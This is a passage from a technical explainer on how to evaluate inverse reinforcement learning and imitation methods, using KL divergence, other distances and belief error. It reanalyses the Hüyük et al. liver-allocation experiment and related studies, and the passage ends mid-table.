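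### What the true probabilities save

Held-out decisions could also separate estimate A from estimate B, but it would take a lot of them. When the centre picks the sicker patient, A's log loss is lower than B's by 0.208. When it picks the healthier patient, A's is higher by 0.560. On average B is better by 0.0225 per decision, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.352, about sixteen times as large. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, the number of decisions $n$ must satisfy

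$$0.0225 = 2 \times \frac{0.352}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which gives about 970. With only 100 held-out decisions, the worse estimate would get the better score about 30% of the time.

This calculation assumes the same probabilities at every decision. A centre that is learning keeps changing its probabilities, so a researcher would have to pool decisions in which the gap between the methods varies, and could say little about any short period. The KL divergence can be used to measure the gap even for a single decision, because it is calculated from the probabilities themselves and doesn't depend on which patient the centre happened to pick.

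The divergence still depends partly on chance, because the method learns from one sampled record of the agent's choices, and another run of the same agent would produce different choices. Researchers therefore need to repeat the whole simulation several times and check how much the divergence varies.

### Catching overfitting without holding anything back

Comparing a method's predictions with the true probabilities also reveals whether it has fitted each recorded choice separately. Suppose such a method gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever patient the centre chose. Its log loss on the decisions used to fit it is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, which looks very good.

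Its KL divergence tells a different story. In 70% of cases the centre picks the sicker patient, and the method's estimate is (0.99, 0.01), with a divergence of 0.78. In the other 30% the estimate is (0.01, 0.99), with a divergence of 2.62. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.78 + 0.3 \times 2.62 \approx 1.33$$

The method's expected log loss on new choices would therefore be 0.61 + 1.33 = 1.94. Predicting 50/50 for every choice would give 0.69.

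The KL divergence revealed the memorisation even though the method had been trained on all of these decisions, because it compares the method's estimate with the probabilities that produced each choice, rather than with the sampled choice itself. The training loss of 0.01 was also a clue, since it is far below the entropy of 0.611. With real data the entropy is unknown, so a researcher can't tell whether a low loss reflects a good method or a very predictable centre.

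Comparing action distributions protects only against overfitting to the sampled choices. A researcher who tries fifty settings of a method and keeps the one with the lowest divergence has fitted that setting to the simulated agents. Checking it would require new agents that were not used for tuning.

### What the average hides

A record contains many decisions, and researchers usually report one average:

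$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x_t),\; q_t(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the context of decision $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the true and estimated policies at that time. The divergence should be computed for each decision before averaging. In the earlier example, the constant estimate of 42.5% for Patient A equals the average of the true chances in the two periods (4% and 81%), so averaging the probabilities first would give a divergence of zero. The divergences for the two periods are 0.40 and 0.31, and their average of 0.35 matches the gap in log loss found earlier.

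Even an average taken in the right order can hide a period when a method does badly. Suppose one method has a divergence of 0.01 at 950 decisions and 0.50 at the other 50, while another has 0.0345 at all 1,000. Both average 0.0345. If the 50 decisions come just after a new guideline, the first method fails when an auditor most wants an answer.

A robotics example shows how much a short stretch of behaviour can matter. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations of tasks that included opening a drawer. The demonstrators paused when they reached the handle, around step 80, before pulling. A policy that saw only the current image could not tell how long the pause had lasted, so it gave some probability to waiting and some to moving. Its prediction error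 was similar to that of a policy using older images, except around step 80. When it controlled the arm, the first policy went wrong at that point and ended up in positions the demonstrations did not cover.

The same difficulty arises with squared error in predicted movements, which Lazzati and colleagues measured instead of KL divergence. They compared policies that use only the current image with non-Markovian policies, which use more. Across 90 tasks, they found little relation between how much better the non-Markovian policies predicted the demonstrators' movements and how much more often those policies completed the task.

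A researcher who has the true probabilities can easily avoid this problem by plotting the divergence against time, reporting the worst run of 50 decisions alongside the average, or averaging separately for each kind of patient.

### Other distances, and the reward at stake

Three other measures are common. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

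It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of options. The Hellinger distance uses square roots of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{H}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$, and the Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root:

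$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q,m)}$$

All three are symmetric and always finite. The table gives their values for the centre with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Estimate | KL | Total variation | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8, 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| B: 0.65, 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
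| Certain: 1, 0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.404 | 0.342 |

The measures agree on the order here, but they don't always. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, an estimate of (0.99, 0.01) has a total variation distance of 0.09, and an estimate of (0.78, 0.22) has one of 0.12. Their KL divergences are 0.144 and 0.050, which reverses the order. Total variation depends only on the size of the errors in probability, whereas KL also depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one, so it heavily penalises an estimate that makes the rare choice far too unlikely. KL is the right measure for a test meant to replace log loss on held-out decisions. Total variation is closer to what matters if someone plans to use the estimated policy to make decisions.

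Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$$

For estimate A, the right-hand side is 0.119 and the actual total variation distance is 0.10. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance. The reverse is false, since the estimate that gives the sicker patient probability 1 has a total variation distance of only 0.30 but an infinite KL divergence.

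The inequality also limits how much reward is at stake in a single decision. If the best and worst options differ in reward by $R$, replacing the centre's action distribution with the estimate changes the expected reward by at most

$$R \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$$

With estimate A, the change is at most 12% of $R$, and it can be a gain. If the sicker patient is the better choice, estimate A earns more than the centre does because it picks that patient more often. The bound also holds for averages, so an average divergence of 0.02 limits the average change to 10% of $R$. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is useless because it allows a change of $R$ or more, and no change can be larger than $R$.

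The bound holds for any reward with that range, so using it doesn't require knowing the centre's actual reward. But a small divergence doesn't show that the method has found that reward, because different rewards can lead to the same choices.

### Reading the number

The most obvious difficulty is the infinite value in the table. A method's KL divergence is infinite if it gives zero probability to any option the centre might choose, however unlikely that choice is. MacKay's example is a person who gives Brazil no chance of winning a football match that Brazil then wins. That person's total log score is infinitely bad, whatever they predict for the other matches.

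A softmax rule with finite weights can give an option a probability close to zero, but never exactly zero. With alpha at 20, an option whose reward is 1 lower than the best one's gets a probability of at most about two in a billion. If the estimated weights produce that gap by mistake, a few such decisions can dominate the average. A researcher can limit this by mixing the estimate with a small uniform probability. With three options and a 1% mixture, the log loss on any one choice can't exceed 5.7. Mixing changes the estimate slightly, so it should be applied to every method in the comparison.

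The divergence also depends on the contexts, so the same wrong weights can produce a divergence of zero for one pair of patients and a large one for another. Suppose a centre puts a weight of 0.6 on severity and 0.1 on waiting time, with alpha at 10, and a method gets the severity weight right but puts waiting time at 0.4. Two patients have severities of 0.8 and 0.5. If they have waited equally long, the divergence is zero. If the sicker patient's waiting time is 0.3 and the other's is 0.9, the centre picks the sicker patient 77% of the time, the method predicts 35%, and the divergence is 0.36.

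Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, make a related criticism of imitation benchmarks. In Atari games, for example, researchers usually test a program under the same conditions as in its training data, which reveals little about how it would cope with new ones. They instead propose a set of mazes in which the walls, start and goal can change, and check that no maze appears in both the training and test sets. An auditor of past decisions can reasonably use the recorded contexts, but predicting how the centre would treat a new kind of patient requires contexts that include such patients.

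Comparing scores between agents is risky for a similar reason. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare forecasting scores on different sets of events. The KL divergence removes one source of unfairness by subtracting the entropy, so an unpredictable agent does not automatically produce worse scores. But the cost of an error still depends on the true probability. For a small error in a two-option decision,

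$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) \approx \frac{(p-q)^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

so errors cost more when the agent is nearly certain. Estimating 0.45 when the truth is 0.50 costs 0.005, and estimating 0.90 when the truth is 0.95 costs 0.017. A method could score worse on a decisive agent than on a wavering one even if its probabilities were equally far off.

A divergence of zero is perfect, but there is no upper limit, and whether 0.03 is acceptable depends on how the estimate will be used. It helps to compare the value with a simple reference, such as a coin toss, which has a divergence of 0.082 in the two-patient example. Estimate A's divergence is about two thirds lower than that, and estimate B's is about 93% lower. For a changing decision-maker, a stricter reference is the best policy that never changes, because an estimate can beat it only by following at least some of the change. Hüyük and colleagues include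 a baseline with equal weights on all features in their published comparison.

### When actions change what comes next

In a contextual bandit, a wrong choice causes a loss at that decision but doesn't affect the next context. The total loss from following an estimated policy is therefore at most the number of decisions times the average loss per decision. In driving or robotics, a wrong action also changes the next situation the imitator faces, which may be unlike any in the demonstrations.

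Suppose an imitator has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps. If a slip reduces the reward by one unit and has no further effect, the expected loss is 0.1. If the imitator never recovers and loses one unit at every step from the slip onwards, the expected loss is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss without recovery to about 19, so that loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

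Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this classic argument is sometimes too pessimistic for behaviour cloning that minimises log loss. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator uses one policy for all steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed limit, the number need not grow with length at all. Their proof compares the distributions of whole attempts instead of adding up errors step by step.

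A similar calculation works for the KL divergence. The divergence between two distributions of whole attempts is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, measured in the situations the expert visits. With 100 steps at 0.001 each, the total is 0.1, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any outcome of the attempt differs by at most 0.22. The limit for a single decision is 0.022, so a small average divergence guarantees less in a sequential task, though it is still informative.

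All this assumes a limited set of discrete actions. With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the guarantee can disappear. If an expert always turns the wheel 12.3 degrees and an imitator always turns it 12.31, the two never take the same action, so their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a continuous expert and still have no chance of matching its actions exactly. Researchers therefore measure the error in the actions themselves, but a small error of that kind is a much weaker guide to what will happen when the imitator acts.

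Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out quickly both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. A learner can still imitate the expert closely on the demonstrated data and then make errors that grow at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. This rate gives a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps.

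The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations do not show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, simple policy that imitates well must make one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow. In a simulation of such a task, random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because their errors did not build up.

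The result applies only to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and add no noise or the same noise everywhere. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices avoid the exponential growth. If the system is stable when left alone, the imitator can commit to a sequence of actions before looking at the state again. If it isn't, the experimenter can add noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data show how the expert corrects small deviations. Lazzati and colleagues later proved that, in smooth deterministic systems, choosing each action from an older observation reduces the growth as much as committing to a sequence does.

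These errors can't build up in a test on semi-synthetic liver data, because the organs and candidates come from the real records and stay the same whatever the simulated agent chooses. They could build up if a hospital let an estimated policy allocate organs, because a patient the policy wrongly passed over would still be on the list for the next organ, and probably sicker.

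## What did the liver-allocation experiment do and find?

Hüyük and colleagues had seven simulated agents allocate donor livers between real patients from American transplant records. They ran their own two algorithms and several older methods on the agents' choices, then compared the estimates with the agents' true choice probabilities and weights. For every agent, one of the two new algorithms came closest on both measures. But the margin over a method that assumes no change was often tiny, and the methods sometimes ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. In the main experiment, there was clear evidence for only one agent that a method followed a change in behaviour.

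### The cases and the true weights

The researchers sampled 500 organ arrivals from the records and two patients for each organ, so every decision was a choice between them. The eight features were blood-group mismatch, age, creatinine, dialysis, INR (a measure of how slowly the blood clots), life support, bilirubin and weight difference.

The researchers also had to give the agents a goal. They fitted a linear regression to the patients who had received a transplant, predicting survival time from the eight features, and used its coefficients as the true reward parameter. This goal is medically plausible, though the real surgeons may have had a different one.

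All seven agents chose by the softmax rule with alpha set to 20. With two candidates, the higher-reward candidate has a 73% chance of getting the organ if the rewards differ by 0.05, 88% if they differ by 0.1, and 98% if they differ by 0.2. The rewards carried random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the difference that produces an 88% preference, so an agent that learned from rewards would need many decisions to become confident.

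Several of the agents start from uniform weights, which here means a weight of -1/8 on every feature. The seven agents were:

- **Stationary:** it knows the true weights from the start and never changes.
- **Sampling:** it updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each reward, and draws one set of weights from that belief for each decision.
- **Optimistic:** it learns in the same way, but adds a bonus to candidates whose reward it is less sure of.
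- **Greedy:** it learns in the same way, but always acts on its mean weights and makes no effort to explore.
- **Stepping:** it uses uniform weights for the first 250 decisions, then switches to the true weights at once.
- **Linear:** it moves from uniform weights to the true ones in equal steps over the whole record.
- **Regressing:** it reaches the true weights at decision 250, then moves back.

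The sampling, optimistic and greedy agents learn from rewards, while the stepping, linear and regressing agents follow a script. Hüyük and colleagues say the regressing agent retains some of its knowledge, but they set the retained share to zero in the experiment, so the agent ends with the uniform weights it started with.

The optimistic and greedy agents turned out to be almost the same. For every method, KL divergence differed between the two by at most 0.001, and belief error by at most 0.007. This may be because the optimistic agent's bonus uses the variance of the predicted reward, whereas the usual rule of this kind uses the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is only 0.01, and a bonus of 0.01 would raise the probability of a choice from 50% to just 55%. The experiment therefore tested closer to six kinds of behaviour than seven.

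### The methods

The simplest serious competitor was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (B-IRL), which assumes one set of weights explains the whole record. The computation starts from some set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that makes the weights more probable given the recorded choices, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. Hüyük and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 steps, kept every tenth of the next 10,000, and averaged the resulting 1,000 sets of weights.

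A simple way to allow for change is to divide the record into periods and run B-IRL separately on each. The researchers tried 5 and 10 equal periods, which gave each fit 100 or 50 decisions. They also tried 500 periods, estimating eight weights from each decision. A more refined version, CP-IRL ("CP" stands for change point), uses the data to decide where to place the boundaries. All these versions fit each period separately, so a decision just before a boundary has no influence on the estimate just after it.

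The two new algorithms share information across time. Bayesian ICB, or B-ICB, assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule. It begins with a guess at the true weights and at the agent's starting belief, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw plausible values for the unseen rewards, given the current guesses and the weights the agent may have used at each decision.
2. Replay the agent's learning with those rewards to get its belief at every decision.
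3. For each decision, draw candidate weights from that belief, favouring those that make the recorded choice more likely.
4. After many rounds of such draws, adjust the guesses so that the whole story becomes more probable.

The researchers ran 100 rounds of adjustment, retained 1,000 draws in each, and gave the algorithm the same alpha and noise level the agents used.

Nonparametric Bayesian ICB (NB-ICB) is the random-walk method. Its prior keeps each weight very close to zero at the first decision, with a standard deviation of about 0.007, which takes roughly 310 decisions to grow to 0.125. Yet the stepping, linear and regressing agents all have weights of -0.125 from the first decision. The recorded choices can overcome this prior, but they have to move the early estimates far from zero.

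### How close were the choice probabilities?

These are the average KL divergences between the true and estimated action distributions over five runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Stationary | Sampling | Optimistic | Greedy | Stepping | Linear | Regressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ICB | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| NB-ICB | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
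| B-IRL | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 5 equal periods | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 10 equal periods | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| CP-IRL, 5 periods | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| CP-IRL, 10 periods | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| One fit per decision | 0.417 | 0.354 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
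| Baseline | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.556 |

B-ICB had the lowest divergence for five agents, and NB-ICB had the lowest for the stepping and regressing agents. By Pinsker's inequality, B-ICB's probabilities were off on average by at most 7 percentage points for the greedy agent, where its divergence was 0.011, and by at most 16 points for the stepping agent, where its divergence was 0.054.

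Many of the improvements over B-IRL are too small to mean much. For the sampling agent, B-ICB scored 0.024 and B-IRL 0.025. For the regressing agent, NB-ICB, B-ICB and B-IRL scored 0.023, 0.024 and 0.025. Since B-IRL does not model change over time, these near ties suggest that modelling it did little to improve the estimated probabilities for those agents.

The gains were larger for the optimistic and greedy agents, where B-ICB roughly halved B-IRL's divergence, and for the stepping agent, where NB-ICB more than halved it. B-ICB did much less well on the stepping agent, which isn't surprising. A Bayesian learner's beliefs shift less as evidence builds up, so a complete switch after 250 decisions is hard to fit with B-ICB.

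Dividing the record into periods mostly made the estimates worse. For the stationary agent, the divergence rose from 0.024 with one period to 0.044 with five, 0.085 with ten and 0.417 with one per decision. Ten equal periods did worse than B-IRL even for the stepping agent, whose switch falls exactly on one of the nine boundaries. Fifty yes-or-no choices are too few to estimate eight weights well. Hüyük and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that these methods don't use the similarity between neighbouring periods.

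Hüyük and colleagues do not specify the direction of the KL divergence or which contexts they average over. The contexts could be the 500 recorded pairs of patients or other pairs that the agent might have met. This matters most for the method with one fit per decision, because each fit uses the agent's choice between one pair of patients and provides almost no information about its choices on other pairs.

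### How close were the weights?

Belief error directly compares the true and estimated mean weights. It sums the absolute differences across the eight features at each decision, then averages those sums over all decisions. A method that was off by 0.02 on every feature at every decision would have a belief error of 0.16.

| Method | Stationary | Sampling | Optimistic | Greedy | Stepping | Linear | Regressing |
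|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ICB | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.234 | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| NB-ICB | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.140 |
| B-IRL | 0.252 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.262 | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| 5 equal periods | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.313 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.292 |
| 10 equal periods | 0.424 | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.398 | 0.386 | 0.388 |
| CP-IRL, 5 periods | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.278 |
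| CP-IRL, 10 periods | 0.409 | 0.462 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.401 |
| One fit per decision | 1.168 | 1.134 | 1.140 | 1.135 | 1.117 | 1.103 | 1.105 |
| Baseline (uniform weights) | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.385 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

B-ICB did best for the stationary agent and the three agents that learn from rewards, and NB-ICB did best for the three that follow a script. Hüyük and colleagues expected this pattern for the six agents that change, because B-ICB's model of learning fits the agents that update by Bayes' rule, while NB-ICB is more flexible.

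It is harder to tell whether the methods followed the change or only found a good average. For the scripted agents, we can work out the lowest belief error that any fixed estimate could reach. The baseline's error for the stationary agent shows that the uniform weights are 0.477 away from the true ones. The stepping agent spends half its time at each set of weights. A fixed estimate's distances from the two sets must add up to at least 0.477, so its average error can't be lower than 0.238. An estimate fixed at the uniform weights reaches this limit.

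NB-ICB's error for the stepping agent was 0.150, far below the limit, so the method must have followed the switch at least in part. B-ICB's error was 0.234, only just below the limit.

The results for the linear agent don't support such a conclusion. The best unchanging estimate for it lies halfway between the uniform and the true weights, and the agent's average distance from that point is a quarter of 0.477, or 0.119. The regressing agent covers the same path out and back at twice the speed, so the smallest average distance an unchanging estimate can achieve is the same. No method got below 0.119 for either agent. NB-ICB came closest, with 0.134 and 0.140.

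This doesn't prove that NB-ICB missed the drift, because it could have followed the drift and still lost accuracy to random error. Finding the best constant estimate would also require knowing the true weights. But for these two agents, a low belief error is not evidence that the method followed the drift.

### A test with two sudden changes

Hüyük and colleagues also ran a separate test of sudden change. In it, hypothetical clinicians chose by waiting time alone, switched to a policy based on the MELD score after a third of 2,500 decisions, and returned to waiting time after two thirds. The contexts again came from the real records and had four features: waiting time, creatinine, INR and bilirubin.

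| Method | Belief error |
|---|---|
| NB-ICB | 0.308 |
| CP-IRL, 5 periods | 0.310 |
| CP-IRL, 10 periods | 0.369 |
| 10 equal periods | 0.422 |
| 5 equal periods | 0.591 |
| B-IRL | 1.158 |
| One fit per decision | 1.661 |

The researchers describe NB-ICB as more accurate than the methods that detect change points. But it leads CP-IRL with five periods by only 0.002, and they report variation of 0.024 and 0.032 for the two methods, so this is a tie. A tie is still a good result for NB-ICB, because its prior favours gradual change.

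The test also suggests why methods that split the record did worse in the main experiment, which seems to be largely because they had too little data. Dividing the record into periods worked poorly with 500 decisions and eight weights, but with 2,500 decisions and four weights it cut B-IRL's error by between half and three quarters.

### Where the two measures disagree

For the stationary, sampling, optimistic and greedy agents, B-IRL had a lower KL divergence than NB-ICB but a higher belief error, so it predicted their choices better but estimated their weights less accurately.

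The belief errors are a weak basis for that second choice, because B-IRL's errors varied widely between runs. For the stationary agent, Hüyük and colleagues report a mean of 0.252 with a standard error of 0.24. If 0.24 were the standard error, four of the five runs would need errors of about 0.01 and the fifth an error of about 1.2. It is more probably the standard deviation, which would fit four runs with an error of 0.15 and one with 0.68.

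The KL divergence for the same agent, 0.024 with a reported spread of 0.02, fits a similar pattern of four runs near 0.015 and one near 0.06. If the runs did follow that pattern, B-IRL came close to B-ICB in most of them and failed badly in one. A single run in which the random search had not settled on good weights could be enough to explain why B-ICB's belief error was less than half of B-IRL's, even though B-IRL's assumption of constant weights is exactly right for the stationary agent.

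Belief error and KL divergence conflict more consistently for CP-IRL. With five periods, letting the data choose the boundaries gave a lower belief error than equal periods for all seven agents, but a higher KL divergence for six of them and the same one for the stepping agent. Hüyük and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that the detected periods can be very short. Weights fitted to a handful of choices can produce extreme probabilities, which greatly increase KL divergence, while the longer periods that remain get better weights.

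The disagreement is largest for the method that fits each decision separately. It beats the baseline on KL for every agent, but its belief error is 2.4 to 4.7 times the baseline's. These agents usually pick the patient they prefer, so a single choice is evidence of which of the two patients the agent prefers, but it barely constrains the eight separate weights.

A large error in a feature's weight can have little effect on the average accuracy of the probabilities if the two candidates rarely differ on that feature. Suppose a method's weight on life support is off by 0.2, and only one pair of patients in a hundred differs on it. This adds 0.2 to the belief error. With alpha at 20, it also turns a true probability of 50% into an estimate of 98% for a pair that differs on life support. The divergence for that pair is 1.3, but the average over all pairs rises by only 0.013.

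### A baseline that doesn't add up

Hüyük and colleagues define their baseline as uniform weights of -1/8 on every feature, which are also the scripted agents' starting weights. The belief errors fit this definition exactly. The baseline's error is 0.477 for the stationary agent and half that for the stepping agent, because the baseline matches the stepping agent's weights for the first 250 decisions.

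The published KL divergences are inconsistent with a baseline that uses uniform weights. Uniform weights would reproduce the stepping agent's probabilities perfectly in the first half of its run, giving a divergence of zero. In the second half, the agent behaves just like the stationary one, for which the baseline's divergence is 0.547. The average should therefore be about 0.27, but the published figure is 0.562. The linear and regressing agents' weights lie between the uniform and the true weights nearly all the time, so their divergences should also be well below 0.547, but the published figures are 0.559 and 0.556.

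The baseline row for KL therefore seems to use some other baseline, but the instructions that Hüyük published with the code don't show which one. They list commands for reproducing the belief errors and the errors in the true weights, but none for the KL divergences. Running the listed commands requires access to the transplant records.

This means we don't know how much any of the other methods improved on uniform weights in predicting choices. In particular, the method with one fit per decision beat the published baseline, but it might not have beaten uniform weights for the stepping, linear and regressing agents. The comparisons between the other methods aren't affected.

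### Recovering what the agent was learning towards

The experiment also tested estimates of the true reward parameter. NB-ICB and the methods that split the record don't estimate it. B-ICB does, and its error ranged from 0.121 for the stationary agent to 0.246 for the regressing one. B-IRL's error ranged from 0.224 to 0.266. Uniform weights would give an error of 0.477.

Two other methods appear only in this comparison. One of them, inverse soft policy improvement (I-SPI), assumes that an agent improves its policy step by step. Here, that means assuming that the agent's weights stay fixed while its choices become less random. I-SPI did about as well as B-IRL, with errors from 0.206 to 0.276.

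T-REX assumes that later choices are better than earlier ones, and infers weights that give the later choices higher rewards. Its errors were between 1.43 and 1.48, about three times those of uniform weights. Hüyük and colleagues explain that patients arrive at random, regardless of what the agent has learned. If later patients happen to be sicker, rewards can fall even as the choices improve, and T-REX will infer the wrong weights.

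B-ICB had the lowest error for every agent, but its margin varied widely. For the sampling agent, its error was 0.149, against 0.206 for I-SPI, the next best. For the regressing agent, the errors were 0.246 and 0.250. The regressing agent moves away from the true weights in the second half of the record, which a Bayesian learner with plenty of evidence would not do.

### Tests of two other inverse-bandit methods

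Researchers have tested other methods for learning from a learner in different ways. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that tries the available options, drops those that look clearly worse than the best, and repeats this in longer and longer phases with a stricter standard each time. An option dropped in the last phase must be only slightly worse than the best one. The observer knows the best option and its reward, so it can estimate the rewards of the options dropped last and solve for the weights.

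Their main score is the relative error, the distance between the estimated and true weights divided by the length of the true weight vector. They also built a semi-synthetic test from film ratings. They summarised each film and user by a short list of numbers, treated a real user's numbers as the true weights, and let a simulated learner choose films for that user.

Averaged over ten users, the observer's relative error was 29% with two features per film and 50% with eight. The learner, which saw the rewards, had errors of 0.4% and 46%. In a similar test on Amazon music ratings with eight features, the observer's estimate of the true weights had a smaller error than the learner's (40% against 59%). Knowing the best reward in advance may have helped the observer.

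Like the liver experiment, this test uses real features and simulated choices. But Guha and colleagues score only the final estimate of the true weights, not the choice probabilities or how the learner's beliefs change over time.

The tests in *IBCB* avoid the problem of held-out data by scoring methods on choices made after the expert has stopped learning. A simulated expert first makes 20,000 choices, updating its policy after every 1,000. It then keeps choosing with its final policy in a separate test phase. Because that policy no longer changes, these later choices are fair held-out data. The score is the share of test decisions in which a method picks the same one of ten options as the expert. The experts are batch-updating versions of the optimistic and sampling agents, and the results here are for synthetic data without added reward noise and for real film data.

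| Expert and data | IBCB | B-IRL | Behaviour cloning | B-ICB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, synthetic | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Sampling, synthetic | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.740 |
| Optimistic, films | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| Sampling, films | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.759 |

B-ICB did worse than B-IRL in all four cases, although it matched or beat B-IRL for every agent in the liver experiment. The two results are compatible. B-ICB assumes the expert learns after every choice, which is wrong for an expert that updates in batches. It was also too slow to run on the full record, so it used only a sample of the decisions. And in a test of the final policy, describing how the expert reached that policy doesn't improve a method's score. The comparison shows that B-ICB's advantage depends on the agent learning in roughly the way the algorithm assumes.

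*IBCB* also scores the estimated reward weights, but by the choices they lead to rather than by their distance from the true weights. It replaces the true weights with the estimated ones, has the expert learn again from the beginning, and counts how often the expert makes the same choices as it did with the true weights. For the optimistic expert on film data, the new method scored 0.870, B-IRL 0.830 and B-ICB 0.746. The true weights scored only 0.891, which suggests that chance alone can lead the same expert to different choices. Wrong weights could also score as well as the right ones if they led the expert to the same choices.

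## Does matching the choices mean the preferences were found?

A method can reproduce a simulated agent's choice probabilities exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still infer the wrong reward weights. Sometimes the error is harmless, because the true and inferred weights lead to the same choices in every possible case. In other cases they agree only on the patients in the record and would lead to opposite choices for others. Wrong weights matter little to an auditor who only wants to know how a centre has been choosing, but they matter to anyone who wants to explain those choices or predict what the centre would do under new rules.

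### What softmax choices can reveal

Let $w$ be the vector of weights and $x_a$ the features of option $a$. Under the softmax rule, the log odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \alpha\, w^{\top}(x_a - x_b)$$

The weights therefore affect choice probabilities only through their product with alpha, and only through differences between the available options. This leaves the weights underdetermined in three ways.

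Adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the same is true in the economists' version of the model, where raising the average of the hidden part of every option's reward by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. So a centre that finds all its candidates promising can make the same choices as one that finds them all hopeless.

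Multiplying the weights by a number and dividing alpha by the same number also leaves the choices unchanged. A centre with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and an alpha of 10 makes the same choices as one with weights of 1.2 and 0.2 and an alpha of 5. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks like an irrational one with a lot at stake.

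Watching the centre learn doesn't determine the scale either. If we double the true weights, the starting belief's mean and standard deviation, and the noise in the rewards, and halve alpha, the centre makes each choice with the same probability as before at every step. An observer who knew the noise level could work out the scale from how fast the centre learns, but in a hospital nobody knows the noise level.

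The remaining problem is that the choices may not determine every feature's weight. A feature that is the same for every option, such as the donor's age, also cancels, so the observer can't estimate its weight from allocation decisions. Decisions to accept or decline an offer can provide that information, because declining means waiting for a different donor. If two features always differ by the same amount between candidates, the observer can estimate only the sum of their weights.

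### Two weightings that agree until the patients change

Suppose the sicker patients in one centre's records have also waited longer, so severity and waiting time always have the same value. The table gives the first patient's chance of getting the organ under two weightings, with alpha set to 10.

| Candidates (severity, waiting time) | Weights 0.6 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: (0.8, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) | 89% | 89% |
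| Recorded: (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) | 80% | 80% |
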